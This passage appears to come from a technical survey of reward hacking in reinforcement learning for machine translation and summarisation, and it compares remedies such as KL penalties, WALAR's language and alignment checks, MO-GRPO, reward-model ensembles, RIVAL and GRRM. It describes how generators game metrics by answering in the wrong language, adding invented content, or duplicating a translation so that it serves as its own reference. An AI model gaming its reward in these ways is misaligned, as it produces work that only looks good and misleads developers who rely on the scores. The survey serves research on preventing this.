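Researchers should also collect human ratings at three or more levels of optimisation, including one beyond the level they recommend, because ratings at only two levels cannot show a peak between them.

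Length, copying and language are easy to check automatically, and a study should report each separately for every language or type of document. For summaries, the best control is a generator that copies just as much, as Ladhak and colleagues used. For translations, language identification finds gross errors but also makes mistakes. At WMT, the program often labelled Serbian in the Latin alphabet as Croatian or Bosnian. Testing the metric on copied text is also not enough. The WMT organisers found that a large version of CometKiwi gave an average of 0.55 to the references and only 0.23 to untranslated source text, but a smaller version had given 0.80 to the Chinese output in Tan and colleagues' Icelandic example.

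Of the studies described so far, Roit and colleagues' work on entailment rewards comes closest to this standard. They report human ratings at two strengths of optimisation, along with figures for length and copying. But their raters did not compare the summaries with those from a model trained on a competing reward.

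## Which changes to the reward or the training preserve the gains?

When a generator exploits its metric, the developer can hold the generator back or change the reward so that the exploit no longer pays. The default is the KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to its starting model π₀. For any two outputs *a* and *b* of the same source, the generator π\* that maximises the KL-penalised objective satisfies

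$$\frac{\pi^*(a \mid x)}{\pi^*(b \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_0(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(b \mid x)} \times e^{(r(x,a) - r(x,b))/\beta}$$

If the metric scores a bad output *a* above a good output *b*, the exponent is positive for every β, so training raises the probability of the bad output relative to the good one however strong the penalty. For example, COMET-QE-DA scored the translation of the whisky heading with five invented rules 2.76 points above the correct one. With β at 1, training multiplies the probability of the invented version relative to the correct one by e^2.76 ≈ 16. With β at 10, the factor is 1.3. The relative probability of a real improvement worth 2.76 points would grow by the same factors, so a stronger penalty suppresses gains as well as exploits.

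The penalty protects against texts that the starting model almost never writes, since an output with a probability of one in a million is still rare when it becomes 16 times as likely. It is less useful against common faults. Pang and colleagues found that repetition in long translations persisted under strong KL penalties. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty had the same effect as stopping early. Liu and colleagues trained LLaMAX, a translation model with 8 billion parameters, on MetricX alone with a weak penalty (a coefficient of 0.01). After training, 92% of its outputs were in the wrong language. They report no run with a stronger penalty.

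### Closing known loopholes

To prevent this, Liu and colleagues add two checks to the reward in their method, WALAR:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if } y \text{ is in the wrong language} \\ \text{MetricX}(x,y) + 20 \times F_1(x,y') & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

When the request was to translate a sentence about tuberculosis into Spanish, MetricX gave a higher score to a Portuguese translation (−1.85) than to a Spanish one that added claims about treatment (−3.11). WALAR uses a program to identify the output's language and gives any output in the wrong language −25, the lowest possible MetricX score.

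The *F*₁ term compares individual words to detect additions and omissions. An embedding model turns each word of the source and the output into a vector, and two words count as aligned if their vectors match well enough in both directions. Dividing the number of aligned pairs by the number of output words gives precision, and dividing it by the number of source words gives recall. *F*₁ is the harmonic mean of the two.

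Suppose a ten-word source has a ten-word translation with nine aligned pairs. *F*₁ is 0.90, which adds a bonus of 18 points to the reward. If the generator adds five invented words, precision falls to 9/15 and the bonus to 14.4. If it writes only six words, all aligned, recall is 6/10 and the bonus is 15. Each fault lowers the bonus by at least 3 points, which in many cases is more than the advantage MetricX gives the padded translation.

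This term would create its own loophole, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. A generator could therefore mix source words into its translation without changing the overall language. A second program finds and masks such passages, and WALAR calculates the alignment on the masked text *y′*.

The table shows how each part affected LLaMAX. The last two columns show averages over 1,414 translation directions. spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU. In the xCOMET figures, outputs in the wrong language receive the minimum score.

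| Reward | Wrong language (%) | Length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 83.0 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4 | 40.0 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX + language check | 4.0 | 79.1 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| Full WALAR reward | 4.4 | 65.2 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human references | 0.0 | 62.0 | – | – |

The language check alone corrected the output language but left spBLEU below its starting value, because the generator still added material. Adding word alignment brought the output length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU above its starting value. The version without word alignment scored slightly higher on xCOMET, although Liu and colleagues say the full reward was best on both metrics. A developer who relied on xCOMET would have concluded that the alignment check was unnecessary.

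The weight of the alignment term also matters. On validation data, spBLEU rose from 12.9 with no alignment term to 18.3 with a weight of 5 and 19.7 with a weight of 20, then fell to 16.7 with a weight of 25. The chosen weight of 20 is close to this sharp drop, and selecting that weight required reference translations.

Native speakers compared translations from before and after WALAR training. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the later version in 42% of cases and the earlier one in 24%, with 34% ties. From English to Kannada, they preferred the later version in 51% and the earlier one in 10%, with 39% ties. These results support a real gain from the method as a whole. But the speakers saw no output from training with only MetricX and the language check, so the evidence that word alignment helps comes from automatic scores.

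WALAR may leave another loophole open. MetricX accepts an optional reference after the translation, and a 0.5-billion-parameter generator learned to write every translation twice, so that the second copy served as a perfect reference for the first. The 8-billion-parameter models did not do this, and Liu and colleagues report no test of the full reward on the smaller model. Their published formula does not limit a word to one aligned pair, so both copies could align with the source and even raise the alignment score.

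The method also doesn't check whether aligned words mean the same thing. "Monday" in a translation would probably align with the source's word for Friday, because their vectors are similar. Like He and colleagues' penalty for wrong length or language, these checks detect only the faults they were designed to detect.

### Balancing several rewards

Adding a second reward does not help if the generator can ignore it. GRPO normally adds the rewards together and then standardises the totals within each group, so the reward whose scores vary most has the most influence. *MO-GRPO* standardises each reward separately before adding:

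$$A_i = \sum_{k} \frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}$$

Here *r*_{k,i} is reward *k*'s score for output *i*, and the mean and standard deviation are for that reward within the group.

One experiment trained a Llama model to translate into Japanese, using BLEURT to reward accuracy and a second score to reward readability. The readability score falls when a text uses difficult Japanese words, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by writing in English. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT.

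The invented group below shows how separate standardisation changes the update.

| Output | BLEURT | Readability | Advantage, ordinary GRPO | Advantage, separate standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese A | 0.70 | 0.40 | −0.75 | 0.13 |
| Japanese B | 0.68 | 0.50 | −0.27 | 0.22 |
| Japanese C | 0.66 | 0.45 | −0.69 | −0.38 |
| English | 0.56 | 0.95 | 1.70 | 0.04 |

Ordinary GRPO reinforces only the English output, because that output's lead in readability is much larger than its deficit on BLEURT. Standardising the two rewards separately gives the lead and the deficit almost equal weight, so the English output gets nearly no reinforcement and Japanese B gets the most.

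Ordinary GRPO standardises the sum of the rewards, so the reward with the larger standard deviation has more influence on the advantage. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of √26 ≈ 5.1. The advantage then has a correlation of 1/5.1 ≈ 0.20 with the first reward and 0.98 with the second. Standardising each reward before summing makes both correlations 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

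The clearest results come from training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to translate English into Chinese, with BLEURT and another readability score as the rewards. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained model's output with the original model's, and the last two columns show how often it preferred the trained model's. The language penalty is a large deduction for any output that a program identifies as not Chinese.

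| Training | Not Chinese (%) | Not Chinese, with language penalty (%) | Preferred (%) | Preferred, with language penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.7 | 14.7 | – | – |
| Ordinary GRPO | 68.7 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 71.5 |
| Separate standardisation | 5.6 | 0.6 | 71.7 | 74.0 |

Separate standardisation prevented most of the damage without anyone first identifying the loophole. However, a simple language penalty worked about as well with ordinary GRPO, and adding separate standardisation to the penalty gained only 2.5 points. Separate standardisation is therefore most useful against imbalances that nobody has noticed.

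Standardising within each group may not be essential either. When the researchers estimated each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older data, and kept them fixed, the generator did not exploit the readability score. Fixed values also avoid magnifying meaningless differences when scores within a group are nearly equal.

The paper acknowledges that equal influence is also a poor choice when one reward is less reliable or less important than the other. With a single reward, the method is identical to ordinary GRPO, so it cannot correct a flaw in that reward.

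### Combining metrics that make different errors

An ensemble combines several reward models that measure the same thing, which can help if their errors differ. Suppose three models each give a good summary 0.6, but give a flawed one 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4. The first model alone would reward the flawed summary more, but its average score is only 0.53, so the ensemble ranks the good one higher.

The benefit of averaging depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If each of *k* models has an error variance of σ² and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average error is

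$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

If each reward model's error has variance σ² and the errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6σ², and adding more models can't reduce it below 0.5σ². A policy trained against the ensemble can still exploit the errors that the models share.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles of reward models, both as rewards in reinforcement learning and for selecting among finished outputs. They found that optimising one reward model did not improve the score from another trained on the same data, so much of the apparent gain was specific to the model that supplied the reward. Ensembles generalised better than single reward models, and those whose members were pretrained from different random seeds did better than those whose members differed only in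 fine-tuning. But some exploits survived in every ensemble because all the members made similar errors.

Pretraining several large models takes a lot of compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) briefly surveys ensembles that need less, in which one large network has either several output layers or several small sets of added weights (LoRA adapters). In a comparison that the survey cites, the LoRA ensembles were more effective against reward gaming. One likely reason is that members that differ only in their output layer share most of their errors.

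### Retraining the metric during optimisation

Unlike an ensemble, which stays fixed while the generator changes, a reward model that keeps learning can correct errors that appear only during training. In *RIVAL*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) began with a fixed reward model for translating Chinese video subtitles into English. They trained it to score GPT-4o's translations above those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen generator. It ranked the translations correctly 99.5% of the time, which Li and colleagues attribute to the uniformity of the data.

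Reinforcement learning against this fixed model failed. The reward kept rising, but by GPT-4o's scores, the quality gap between the generator's translations and GPT-4o's own narrowed at first and then widened. The generator had learned to add content that was not in the source, a fault that the reward model had little chance to learn to penalise from the generator's original translations.

RIVAL therefore alternates between training the generator and training the reward model. The generator trains against the current reward model, then translates a new batch of subtitles. The reward model then learns to score the GPT-4o translations above this batch and some of the generator's older translations. If the generator has begun to invent sentences, the new batch contains them, so the reward model can learn to give them low scores.

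GPT-4o rated the results on four criteria from 1 to 4, including accuracy and completeness. "Fine-tuning" is ordinary next-word training on the GPT-4o translations.

| Subtitle translation | GPT-4o rating | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 3.13 | 64.03 |
| Fine-tuning | 3.46 | 65.89 |
| RIVAL, first round | 3.26 | 65.22 |
| RIVAL, second round | 3.68 | 66.27 |
| RIVAL, third round | 3.53 | 66.49 |

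Retraining the reward model postponed overoptimisation but did not remove it. The rating rose clearly in the second round, then fell in the third while CometKiwi kept rising. Li and colleagues think that preferences alone constrain the generator too little, so they gave the reward model a second output, which predicts a translation's BLEU score without using the reference.

They tested this version on WMT data instead of subtitles. From English to Chinese, BLEU fell from 33.3 to 30.1 over the three rounds with preferences alone, but rose from 34.8 to 39.4 with predicted BLEU added. CometKiwi rose in both cases. This is encouraging, but training on predicted BLEU should raise BLEU, and fine-tuning had already reached 38.8. Because the subtitle data had no human references, nobody knows whether adding predicted BLEU would have prevented the third-round fall on subtitles.

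Fresh human labels would also keep the reward model up to date. The labellers in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* could prefer either of the two summaries they compared, whereas RIVAL always labels GPT-4o's translation (on subtitles) or the reference (on WMT data) as better, even when the generator's translation is equally good or better. As the generator improves, more of these labels become wrong, and the reward model may learn to recognise GPT-4o's style instead of quality. Human labels avoid this problem but cost money in every round.

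### Ranking translations together

GRPO depends on distinguishing better translations from worse ones within a group, but most metrics score each translation alone. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *GRRM* that language-model judges scoring translations separately often give the maximum score to several candidates. Across their test sets, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the maximum to between 28% and 64% of translations when scoring them separately, but to between 22% and 40% when scoring the whole group together. A group in which every translation gets the maximum provides no training signal for GRPO.

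GRRM is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads a source and up to four translations, writes a comparison, ranks the translations and scores each one. It first learned from Gemini's assessments of Chinese–English translations. It then trained with reinforcement learning, where its reward depended mainly on the share of pairs it put in the same order as Gemini. If Gemini's order is A, B, C and GRRM's is A, C, B, two of the three pairs match and GRRM receives 0.67.

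On average, GRRM ordered 64.4% of pairs correctly in the external tests, compared with 48.6% for a similar model that scored translations separately and 60.2% for a large version of CometKiwi. Most of its lead over CometKiwi comes from a set of difficult idioms and slang, where GRRM scored 73.9% and CometKiwi 46.7%. CometKiwi was slightly better on four of the five sets with human ratings. The idiom test measures how often a model picks the human reference over another translation. Half of GRRM's training groups were set to include a reference, so it may have learned to recognise them.

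Yang and colleagues then trained the same generator with different rewards. The table shows scores from another language model, gpt-oss-120b, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Reward | English to Chinese | English to seven European languages |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 76.8 | 65.7 |
| BLEURT | 85.5 | 82.0 |
| CometKiwi | 84.5 | 75.4 |
| Preference-trained reward model | 77.0 | 64.9 |
| Judge scoring translations separately | 45.5 | 8.2 |
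| GRRM | 87.9 | 83.9 |

With the separate judge or the preference-trained model as the reward, the generator often answered in English when asked for another language. GRRM was also trained only on Chinese–English data but did not cause this failure. A plausible explanation is that GRRM ranks answers jointly, and an English answer looks wrong next to one in the requested language, even if it looks fluent and accurate alone. But joint ranking may not explain the whole difference, because the separate judge was also a much less accurate metric, barely above the 40% that random guessing achieves. BLEURT also avoided the failure, but it used reference translations, which GRRM does not need.

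Yang and colleagues point out a weakness in joint ranking. If all four translations contain the same serious mistake, GRRM can still rank one of them first, and GRPO will reinforce that translation. In WALAR, four outputs in the wrong language all get −25, and none is reinforced. A rule that detects serious faults could therefore complement joint ranking.

GRRM is also slower than BLEURT or CometKiwi because it writes out its comparison. Yang and colleagues used no KL penalty when training the generator, but added a small amount of ordinary next-word training on samples that scored above the group average. They did this to prevent sudden collapses, so the ranking was not their only safeguard.

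### Which remedies have the best evidence

The human judgments in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* support using a KL penalty in summarisation. The newer remedies for translation have much less support from human judgments.

| Remedy | Judges of translation quality | Comparison that tests the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Language and alignment checks (WALAR) | People for two language pairs; Gemini 3 Flash and metrics for the rest | MetricX with and without each check, on metrics only |
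| Separate standardisation (MO-GRPO) | GPT-4o-mini and metrics | Ordinary GRPO with the same rewards |
| Retrained reward model (RIVAL) | GPT-4o and metrics | The first round, before retraining |
| Joint ranking (GRRM) | Four language models and metrics | Four other rewards |

The RIVAL study used ratings from three volunteers only to check GPT-4o's ratings, which were similar. This makes GPT-4o's ratings more credible, although GPT-4o had also written the translations that the generator was trained to match. GRRM's judges included two language models released after the main experiments, and both preferred its translations to those of SeedX-PPO, a leading 7-billion-parameter translation model. GPT-5.6-Luna preferred GRRM's translations in 56% of the difficult cases and SeedX-PPO's in 40%. Agreement between judges makes it less likely that the result came from one judge's bias, but language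 models can favour the same style.

None of the four translation studies shows that its remedy still works after much longer training. Liu and colleagues report only one length of training for WALAR. RIVAL's third round is the closest to such a test, and the subtitle ratings fell. Yang and colleagues show that GRRM's reward was still rising gradually when the separate judge's reward had almost reached its maximum, but a rising reward does not show that quality is rising. *MO-GRPO* varies the number of translations per group rather than the length of training. With ordinary GRPO, going from two translations to six lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64, while readability rose from 0.77 to 0.87. With separate standardisation, BLEURT rose from 0.68 to 0.69 and readability barely changed.

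Simple checks for language and length are the best first step, because they take little effort and prevent severe failures. When there are several rewards, standardising each one separately takes almost no extra work. Retraining the reward model is the only one of these remedies that can correct an exploit nobody anticipated, but it needs reliable new labels, and human raters would be most useful for providing them.
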